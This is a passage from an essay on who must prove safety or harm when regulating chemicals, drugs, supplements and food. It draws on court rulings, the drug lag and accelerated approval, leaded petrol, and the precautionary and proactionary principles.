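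For existing chemicals, the burden of persuasion stayed with the EPA. Congress made the case easier to prove, set deadlines, and required the agency to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at any time. Each evaluation takes about three years, so the minimum is about seven chemicals a year, from a list that now has about 85,000. Congress also did not require a full risk evaluation for certain chemicals that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* describes one result, the 2021 rule on the flame retardant decaBDE, which the agency tightened in 2024.

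### The reform in court

Two rulings in 2024 limited the EPA's new powers. A federal appeals court threw out an EPA order requiring companies to fill gaps in the toxicity data on a chemical. Borst (2024), in *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*, reports that the EPA must have "substantial evidence" even to justify a demand for tests. The agency therefore still needs evidence before it can order the tests that would provide more, although the reform made this problem less severe.

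The other case was about whether a use was new. The EPA discovered that Inhance, a company that treats plastic containers with fluorine, was creating PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals. The agency tried to stop this with its faster powers over any "significant new use". But Inhance had used the process for forty years, and the Fifth Circuit thought that calling it new "defies common sense", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA*. Although the EPA had only just learned of the hazard, it had to use its slower powers over existing chemicals because the process was old.

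Also in 2024, the EPA issued a rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The agency's 2020 evaluation, completed during President Trump's first term, had found an unreasonable health risk in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses. The rule banned 40 uses and put strict controls on the other 13. In May 2025, the agency stopped defending two of the legal positions behind the rule (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, finding that "substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision" (quoted in Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026).

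According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court wanted a separate finding of risk for each use instead of one for the whole chemical. The court also faulted the EPA for assuming without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) notes that the Act's "substantial evidence" test is stricter than the one courts usually apply to agencies. Although Congress had deleted the "least burdensome" requirement, the EPA must still prove for each use that its restrictions go no further than the risk requires.

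In March 2024, by contrast, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, with phase-out periods that ran from months to years. The agency considered revising the ban in 2025 but decided against it in July. Industry groups argued in court that the ban went too far, while a union and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. At the hearing in June 2026, the government's lawyer argued that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical", according to ADAO (2026), a health group among the challengers.

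The Fifth Circuit did not answer that question, because Judge Engelhardt's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (November 2026) dismissed every challenge on the ground that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. Challengers carry the burden of production on injury, so this time the missing evidence favoured the EPA. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The ban came 33 years after the same court struck down its predecessor, and it doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings.

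The EPA has been reconsidering other parts of its programme. In March 2026 it told a court that it would propose a revised rule on the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene that summer and finish it in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026). A broader proposal would let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) describes it as the third version of the risk evaluation procedures since 2016, and notes that both chambers of Congress were considering draft bills to amend the Act.

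In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law. By November, the law looked unlikely to change before the new Congress took office. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) expected the outgoing Congress at most to renew the fees that companies pay under the Act.

### Benzene: how much risk must a regulator show?

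In 1980, the Supreme Court had faced a similar question about workplaces. Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little direct evidence of harm at 10. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly manage.

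In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Court rejected the new limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA must first show that the existing limit more likely than not leaves workers with a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable science supported them. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

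A one-in-a-thousand risk is hard to detect directly. Suppose 7 in every 1,000 people get a disease anyway and a lifetime of exposure at work adds one more case. A study would have to follow about 45,000 exposed workers for life to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance threshold. Regulators therefore usually estimate low-dose risks from high-dose studies, and the result depends on what they assume about doses in between. Without Stevens's allowance for cautious assumptions, OSHA could hardly ever have met the burden of proof for a risk of that size.

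OSHA gathered more evidence and adopted the same limit in 1987. It now estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million throughout a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's guide. The ruling forced the agency to produce a much better case, but the old limit stayed in force for the seven years this took.

### Dietary supplements and the ephedra ban

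US law puts the burden of proof on the government more explicitly for dietary supplements than for almost any other product that people swallow. Under a 1994 law, a company can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without approval. If an ingredient was not on the US market before that law, the company must usually send the FDA evidence of its safety 75 days before sale, but it still does not need the FDA's approval. To remove a supplement, the FDA generally has to show that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people take it as the label suggests. Under the statute, the government has the burden of proof "on each element".

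The FDA's attempt to restrict ephedra tested this rule. The herb contains stimulants similar to adrenaline, and companies sold it for weight loss and energy. The FDA proposed dose limits in 1997 but withdrew most of the proposal in 2000, after the GAO criticised its evidence. Much of that evidence consisted of reports from users who had suffered heart attacks, strokes or seizures. Such reports rarely prove that a product caused the illness, because some users would have fallen ill anyway.

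Companies did not then have to give the FDA the complaints they received. One large seller, Metabolife, handed over more than 14,000 in 2002, under pressure from investigators. In 2003, a review of clinical trials found that ephedra produced modest short-term weight loss and raised the risk of palpitations and psychiatric symptoms. The trials were too small to show whether it caused rarer events such as strokes. The death of a professional baseball player that year increased pressure on the FDA, and in 2004 the agency banned all supplements that contained the herb's stimulants.

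A company whose product supplied a low daily dose of ephedra challenged the ban and won in 2005. The judge held that the FDA had wrongly expected supplements to have a proven benefit and that it lacked evidence of harm at low doses. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2006. It held that whether a supplement's risk is "unreasonable" depends partly on its benefits, and that the FDA had shown that the risks of ephedra outweighed its small benefits at any dose.

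The government can therefore meet this burden without a trial proving that the product causes deaths. But the ban came seven years after the first proposal, even though the product had drawn an unusually large number of complaints and had a plausible way of causing harm. Congress has since required companies to report serious adverse events.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

A new food additive needs FDA approval, as the cyclamate case showed. But the same 1958 law exempts ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Congress had familiar foods such as vinegar and pepper in mind. A company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. If it does send a notice and the agency raises doubts, the company can withdraw the notice and still sell the ingredient at its own legal risk.

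Legally, the company must meet the same standard of safety as for an additive, and it must have publicly available evidence that experts would accept. But the company itself judges whether it has met that standard. Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA. In every case, the experts who had judged the ingredient safe worked for the manufacturer or a consulting firm, or sat on a panel that one of them had chosen.

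The FDA can act without proving harm if it shows that experts no longer agree an ingredient is safe. It did this in 2015 with partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, which had been used for decades. But the agency can't question an ingredient it doesn't know is in use. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil product, and its maker traced the problem to tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA did not announce until 2024 that there was too little evidence for tara flour to count as generally recognised as safe. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the agency to explore stopping companies from declaring ingredients safe on their own.

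### What an injured person has to prove

If no regulator acts, a person who falls ill can sue. The plaintiff normally has to show that, more likely than not, the substance can cause the disease (general causation) and caused it in this case (specific causation). Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges also have to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the evidence, so a plaintiff with too little scientific evidence may never get a jury trial.

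Specific causation is especially hard for common diseases. Suppose that 100 people in a group would normally develop a cancer, and that exposure to a chemical raises the number to 150. The chemical then accounts for 50 of the 150 cases, but usually nobody can tell which ones. If *RR* is the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people, the chance that exposure caused a given case is roughly

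(*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

Here *RR* is 1.5, so the chance is one in three. All 150 people would lose if they had no other evidence, and the maker would pay nothing for 50 cancers. If exposure had instead raised the number of cases to 250, the chance would be 60%. All 250 could then win, including the 100 who would have become ill anyway. The outcome changes when exposure doubles the risk, and some courts have used doubling as a threshold. Others let plaintiffs rely on individual evidence, such as a very high dose or the absence of other known risk factors. The formula also assumes that exposure adds new cases. If it instead makes people ill earlier than they would have been, it may have harmed more of them than the formula implies.

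Asbestos plaintiffs with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, could more easily show what had caused their disease, because it is rare among people who never had contact with asbestos. It was harder to show whose asbestos had caused it. Clarence Borel, who died before his case was decided, had spent more than 30 years installing insulation made by many companies. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit let a jury hold several makers responsible, because each exposure could have contributed to his disease. The court also held that manufacturers must test their products and warn of dangers that they could have discovered. The decision made mass asbestos litigation possible, but people had already been exposed for decades.

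A new technology usually lacks the long studies of exposed people that made such cases possible. If its harms are spread thinly over a large population, each victim's claim may also be too weak to be worth bringing, even when the total damage is large. Suing before anyone falls ill is harder still. As Gelman points out, neither the federal court in the 2026 asbestos case nor the workers' compensation system treats a higher risk of disease as an injury. A firefighters' union had cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court called its claim of increased risk conjecture. Some states let exposed people recover the cost of medical check-ups, but they usually have to wait until they become ill.

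## What has each arrangement prevented, and what has it cost?

Economists have mostly looked for false refusals among medicines, whose developers have long had to show safety. Environmental researchers have mostly looked for false approvals among chemicals and fuels that stayed on sale while evidence of harm built up. The two groups rarely measure losses the same way.

### Did the 1962 drug law cost more than it saved?

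Far fewer new drugs reached American patients after 1962, when Congress required proof of effectiveness and ended automatic approval. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) counts 233 new chemical entities (drugs whose active substance nobody had sold before) in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to put a dollar value on this change. He estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand for medicines from 1948 to 1962, used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared later without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. To measure the benefit, he reasoned that if useless drugs had been common before 1962, doctors would have prescribed them less as they gained experience. Sales of new drugs fell little over their first four years.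 *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman 1977) reports his estimates that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year. Peltzman's comparison of safety gains with the losses from delay was much more speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had averted.

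In Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. It later added that researchers had used up the easier discoveries. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, argued that the thalidomide disaster had itself made doctors and companies more cautious, and that it would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

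Grabowski and colleagues reject the claim about important drugs, because most academic lists showed a decline and new drugs' share of sales fell from 20% to 5.5%. But they accept that other causes are a serious problem for Peltzman, since he attributes to the law any shortfall that demand doesn't explain. His estimate of the benefit is also open to doubt. Expert ratings he collected suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, before or after the law. But by 1984 the FDA had reviewed the medicines it had approved for safety alone and classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Many of those were combinations of older ingredients, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but doctors had evidently kept prescribing many ineffective products.

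Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and shock from thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set at 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
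|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Drug research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, then fell faster in Britain once its own rules tightened. Adjusting for the British trend gives an estimate that the American law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. This is better evidence than Peltzman's, although the British figures include only two years before 1962. The method probably understates the law's effect, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and its companies developed drugs with the American market in mind. The estimate covers only the cost per drug, so it doesn't show whether the missing drugs would have done more good than harm.

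### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, looked at particular drugs instead. He compared the medicines that became available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of those available in only one country, and surveyed doctors in both. The United States was well behind Britain. British doctors considered many of the missing drugs important, while most American doctors had not heard of them. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects.

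The FDA told the Senate in 1973 that Americans were missing no valuable drug that was known to be safe and effective. As Seidman points out, this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA decided which drugs counted as known to be safe and effective. A year later, the head of its drug bureau accepted that some of the missing drugs offered benefits and that the legal standards inevitably caused some lag. The standards were not the only cause of the lag. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several staff members attributed this to a single sceptical official who could block them.

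At the 1973 hearings, Peltzman had named two heart drugs that were on sale in Britain but not in the United States. One of them, practolol, suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take the American alternative. But it also caused a syndrome affecting the eyes, skin and mucous membranes, and in some patients it thickened the lining of the abdomen. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, used British side-effect reports to work out how long the abdominal damage took to appear. Britain withdrew practolol, and *Testing times* calls it the country's worst drug disaster of the 1970s. A count of missing drugs would treat practolol as a loss to American patients, although the delay had protected them. One drug does not overturn Wardell's comparison, but it shows that a comparison made too early will miss harms that are slow to appear.

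### What did faster review gain and lose?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To set an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the fees all the damage from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 56,000 years of life. This figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

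Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the same year that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their figures. If the finding is right, the danger comes from hurried decisions near a deadline, and extra reviewers would still be worthwhile.

Mulligan (2021) examined two later changes in *Peltzman Revisited*. He found that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 increased competition and lowered prices, which more than made up for a weaker incentive to innovate. He also found that the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and helped the wider economy recover. But the vaccines are a poor guide to the effects of requiring less proof, because their makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of people. They saved time by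 overlapping the stages and manufacturing doses before they had the results.

### How strict should the test for a drug be?

The FDA usually applies the same threshold, a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes a trial, to every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the threshold would be if regulators minimised the total expected harm to patients. Leaving aside harm during the trial, the quantity to minimise is

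A drug approval standard can do harm by passing useless drugs or by failing drugs that work. Its expected harm per drug tested is (share of drugs that are useless × chance that a useless drug passes × harm from its side effects) + (share that work × chance that a working drug fails × harm from the disease).

A looser threshold approves more drugs that don't work and rejects fewer that do. A larger trial reduces both kinds of error, but it exposes more participants to a drug that may be useless and makes everybody else wait longer for one that works. In the model, the threshold and the size of the trial are therefore set together.

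Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm from each disease by adding deaths to years lived with disability (weighted by severity) and dividing the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For the side effects of a useless drug, they used 0.07, a figure for American medical treatment in general. By these figures, wrongly refusing a drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one, while for prostate cancer a wrongful refusal does somewhat less harm than a wrongful approval. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is the final version of this analysis.

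| Chance that a useless drug passes | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional threshold | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Recommended in 2015 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Recommended in 2019 | 23.9–27.8% | 1.2–1.5% |

The 2015 version covers 25 leading causes of death. For 20 of them, it recommends a looser threshold than the usual one. For the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer, it recommends a stricter one.

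The principle is persuasive, but the numbers depend heavily on an assumption that half of the drugs tested work. If 30% work, which is closer to the share of drugs that get past phase 3, the 2015 formula gives a threshold for pancreatic cancer of about 11%, and if 10% work, it gives about 4%. The model also counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a working drug, though many cancer drugs add only weeks or months of life. Correcting for that would make the threshold stricter still. A single score for prostate cancer also averages men who will never need treatment with men who are dying of it.

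The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for some serious diseases, but mostly by changing what a trial has to measure, not the threshold its results must meet. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, issued in January 2026, covers trials that combine new results with earlier evidence. The first design approach it describes still calibrates the trial to the conventional error rate.

### Seventy years of leaded petrol

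The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 cases in which authorities acted late or not at all. The first reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, from 1974. A second volume (2013) adds more cases, five of which show the benefits of responding quickly, according to PreventionWeb. The editors set out to learn from hazards, so the cases illustrate how warnings go unheeded but cannot show how often a warning turns out to be right.

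The European Environment Agency's contents list for the 2013 volume includes a chapter on lead in petrol by Herbert Needleman and David Gee. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers who handled the compound at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales while a government committee examined about 250 men, mainly drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and recommended further studies. Sales resumed, and industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

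In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The EPA ordered reductions in the lead content of petrol in 1973. The manufacturers sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving that lead from petrol had already harmed anyone. Needleman and colleagues reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to do so in 2021.

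In 2002, Grosse and colleagues estimated part of the cost. The average amount of lead in young American children's blood fell by more than 80% between the late 1970s and the late 1990s. Using studies that linked lead to intelligence, they calculated that children gained 2.2 to 4.7 IQ points. They then used the link between test scores and earnings to value the gain at $110–319 billion for each year's group of two-year-olds. The range is wide because both links are uncertain. Some of the fall came from removing lead from paint and food cans, but even the low figure implies that each year of delay was very expensive.

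Making the industry prove safety in 1923 might not have kept leaded petrol off the market. Tests at the time looked for obvious poisoning, and the committee found too little of it among the drivers to justify a ban. Requiring the industry to repeat the proof as methods improved would probably have been more effective, because the further studies the committee wanted would then have been a condition of sale.

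### How many false alarms were there?

Critics of precaution often claim that it leads governments to regulate imaginary risks. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They collected 88 alleged examples from the literature, mostly from a few books by such critics, and compared each with scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and the later evidence gave "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist.

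| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government had regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had overlooked another risk | 7 |
| Regulation reduced one risk but could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. The swine flu alarm did the most harm. After an outbreak at an army base in 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people had the injection. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disorder in about one person in 100,000 to 200,000. The programme cost over $100 million, and compensation and legal costs probably added about as much again.

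The review shows convincingly that many popular examples of overregulation are wrong, including the critics' examples of acid rain, PCBs and damage to the ozone layer. But Hansen and Tickner's method cannot support their further conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". It puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, so all 32 unresolved cases count against the critics. One is cyclamate, which American consumers had by then gone without for more than 40 years. Another 32 cases had a clear verdict on the original risk, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out rules that cost far too much for a small but real risk, as well as products that companies gave up on before anyone could study them. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

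Only two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product. Precaution can also mean doing something risky, as it did in the other two cases. The swine flu precaution was a mass medical treatment, and in the maize case the government encouraged farmers to plant more.

### When part of the proof comes later

Accelerated approval, used mainly for cancer drugs, allows a drug onto the market based on an indirect measure before the company has confirmed that it benefits patients. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* credits it with bringing in treatments that have transformed care, such as pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer. The share of approvals that are later confirmed depends on what evidence is counted as confirmation.

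Accelerated approval has a fairly good record, judged by the FDA's own decisions. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* follows 166 accelerated approvals for particular cancers from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the agency had converted 102 (61%) to full approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 were still unresolved. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and a quarter of withdrawals took almost eight years or longer.

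The results look weaker when judged by whether patients lived longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases (43%) and neither in 19 (41%). The other seven had no results yet.

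The two sets of figures differ partly because the FDA often accepts another indirect measure as confirmation. Liu and colleagues studied 48 conversions, and 29 relied on one. HealthDay's *AACR* reports that 40% of the conversions rested on overall survival and 44% on how long patients went before their cancer grew. In one case the agency granted full approval despite a negative trial.

A drug may work even if its trial does not show longer survival. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect, and some trials are too small to detect a modest gain. On the other hand, using published data for drugs whose trials were unfinished may have overstated the benefit, according to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*.

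The time taken to withdraw an accelerated approval has fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time taken to convert one to full approval has risen from 1.6 years to 3.6. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Liu welcomed the faster withdrawals because patients spend less time exposed to ineffective drugs. The slower conversions may mean that companies are gathering better evidence, or merely that they are taking longer. A December 2022 law simplified withdrawal and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Most of the approvals in these studies came before that law, so they provide little evidence of how well the stricter rules work.

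### Why nobody can simply add up the results

Peltzman measured consumer losses in dollars, Wardell counted drugs, Philipson's group counted years of life and Grosse's group valued IQ points. Converting everything into money would still not produce a fair total. Grosse's estimate for lead is hundreds of times larger than Peltzman's estimate of the annual loss from drug regulation, but it covers one exceptionally harmful product, while Peltzman's covers a whole industry.

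The victims of false approvals are also easier to find than the victims of false refusals. Injured patients can testify, whereas a person who dies for lack of a drug that nobody developed usually does not know it could have existed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. This imbalance pushes regulators towards false refusals.

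Officials can face the opposite pressure when environmental harms are slow. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later. Refineries knew what it would cost to remove lead from petrol, but parents could not tell that the lead had lowered a child's IQ by three points. Officials are therefore likely to be too strict where harm is sudden and easy to trace, and too lenient where it is slow and widespread.

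Results also do not transfer easily from one sector to another. A patient with pancreatic cancer can agree to take a risky drug and may benefit from it, whereas children who breathed lead had no choice and gained almost nothing. The harm from wrongly refusing a product also depends on the alternatives, as with titanium dioxide in food and in medicines. Mulligan adds that a refusal does not always protect people, because those who cannot get an approved treatment may turn to unregulated ones.

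Finally, regulators and companies decide which products researchers get to compare. Regulators examine the riskiest products most closely, so recall rates for medical devices are a poor measure of the value of full review. Accelerated approval goes to drugs for hard-to-treat diseases, where many candidates would fail under any rule. The FDA approval times that Grabowski and colleagues used cover only approved drugs, not those that companies abandoned during testing. Companies also never seek approval for products they expect to fail. Some of those products would have been dangerous and others valuable, but nobody has the data to count how many there were of each.

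## Should innovators have to prove safety, and can it be done?

Nobody can add up past losses fairly, so people who disagree about the burden of proof also argue from principle. Some want anyone who introduces a risky technology to show that it is acceptably safe, while others want anyone who restricts a technology to justify the restriction. Both camps rely on short statements whose exact wording matters, and the most widely accepted one doesn't say who has the burden.

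### What the principles say

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* (Applegate, 2002) points out that the text doesn't assign the burden of proof, so a country could follow it and still require its regulators to prove harm in every case. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) describes it as a rule about which arguments are valid, since it doesn't require any particular action.

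The Wingspread statement goes further and says the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. It came from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The text, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), also calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm", even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The organisers' announcement went further still, saying that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness".

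The philosopher Max More wrote the best-known opposing principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the premise that the freedom to innovate is valuable and concludes that "the burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". More would consider a restriction only if the possible harm is reasonably likely and severe. Decision-makers would also have to count the opportunities lost to a restriction, treat natural and technological risks alike, and revisit their decisions.

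In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the legal scholar Noah Sachs defines strong precaution more carefully than the Wingspread statement does. Under his definition, regulation should presumptively apply when a product or activity poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand them, and the proponent has the burden of overcoming that presumption. Sachs added the word "serious", which the Wingspread statement lacks, because precautions are too expensive to use against trivial dangers. The presumed regulation can also be milder than a ban, such as a warning label or a limit on certain uses.

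| | What triggers it? | Who must persuade? | How strongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wingspread | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | The proponent | Not stated |
| Sachs | A serious threat to health or the environment | The proponent | As the legislature decides |
| More | A proposal to restrict a technology | Whoever wants the restriction | Significant probability and severity |

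### Does a duty of precaution shift the burden by itself?

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, and a company called Botnia built one of them. Argentina sued in 2006 under a 1975 treaty on the use of the river. It argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. Uruguay replied that only explicit treaty language could reverse the burden of proof.

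In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice agreed with Uruguay that Argentina had to prove the pollution it alleged, although the court expected Uruguay to cooperate by supplying evidence. The court accepted that precaution might help it interpret the treaty, and summarised its position as a "precautionary approach without reversal of the burden of proof". It held that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate, but it found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river and awarded no compensation.

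The default also favoured the mill. The court found that the treaty did not forbid construction once the negotiation period had ended, even while the case was pending. By the time of the judgment, the mill had been running for more than two years.

In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge wrote that both countries had invoked the precautionary principle and that the majority, by saying too little about it, had missed "a unique occasion" to develop the law. A book chapter, *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle* (2011), argues that international courts may already have the power to reverse the burden, and that fairness and the protection of health can justify doing so. The judgment concerned one treaty between two states, so it doesn't prevent a legislature from putting the burden on developers. But a general commitment to precaution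 is unlikely to shift the burden to them unless the text says so, as the US drug law does.

### Why put the burden on the innovator?

Sachs's main practical argument is that if companies can't sell a product until they have shown acceptable safety, the profit motive gives them a reason to pay for tests. A company already knows what its product contains, how it is made and how customers will use it, so it can usually test the product more cheaply than an outsider. Without a requirement to show safety, a company that loses nothing by staying silent has little reason to test. The 1976 US chemicals law discouraged testing in this way, and Sachs adds that another reason not to test was that injured people could use the results in court. He borrows the term "strategic ignorance" for this failure to test.

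This argument supports a burden of production more clearly than a burden of persuasion. A law could require companies to hand over test results and still leave the regulator to prove that a product is too dangerous, as the EU does for most chemicals. Sachs answers that the law needs a rule for the doubts research can't resolve. Scientists may never be sure, for example, what very low doses of a chemical do. The law does need such a rule, but that doesn't show that the company should lose. The incentive argument also assumes that somebody can check the company's work, which the FAA failed to do adequately with the 737 MAX.

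Sachs argues on moral grounds that a company which profits from exposing the public to a serious risk owes the public a justification. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, explains why more fully. Risk analysts usually weigh total risks against total benefits, regardless of who bears or receives them. A polluting factory can pass this test because it makes a whole country slightly richer, even though its neighbours bear all the danger and get only a small share of the gain. Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Outside exceptional cases, he would override this right only in that person's own interest. The factory would then have to justify exposing each neighbour, and a large national benefit would not be enough.

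Taken strictly, this right would rule out many ordinary activities, including driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk. It is more convincing when a risk is serious and the people exposed cannot refuse it, as with lead in petrol. More's principle also rests on a moral claim, that restricting people's freedom needs a justification, and this claim is stronger when users accept the risk themselves. A regulator who stops a dying patient from trying a drug interferes with a choice that mainly affects the patient. The two moral arguments therefore conflict less than the slogans suggest, because they support different burdens of proof depending on who faces the danger and whether they agreed to it.

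Sachs partly accepts this. He would leave skydiving, surgery and power tools mostly to consent, insurance and lawsuits. He would keep strong precaution for serious risks that people have not agreed to and that courts handle badly after the fact, for instance because the harm is widespread or the company could not pay for it.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

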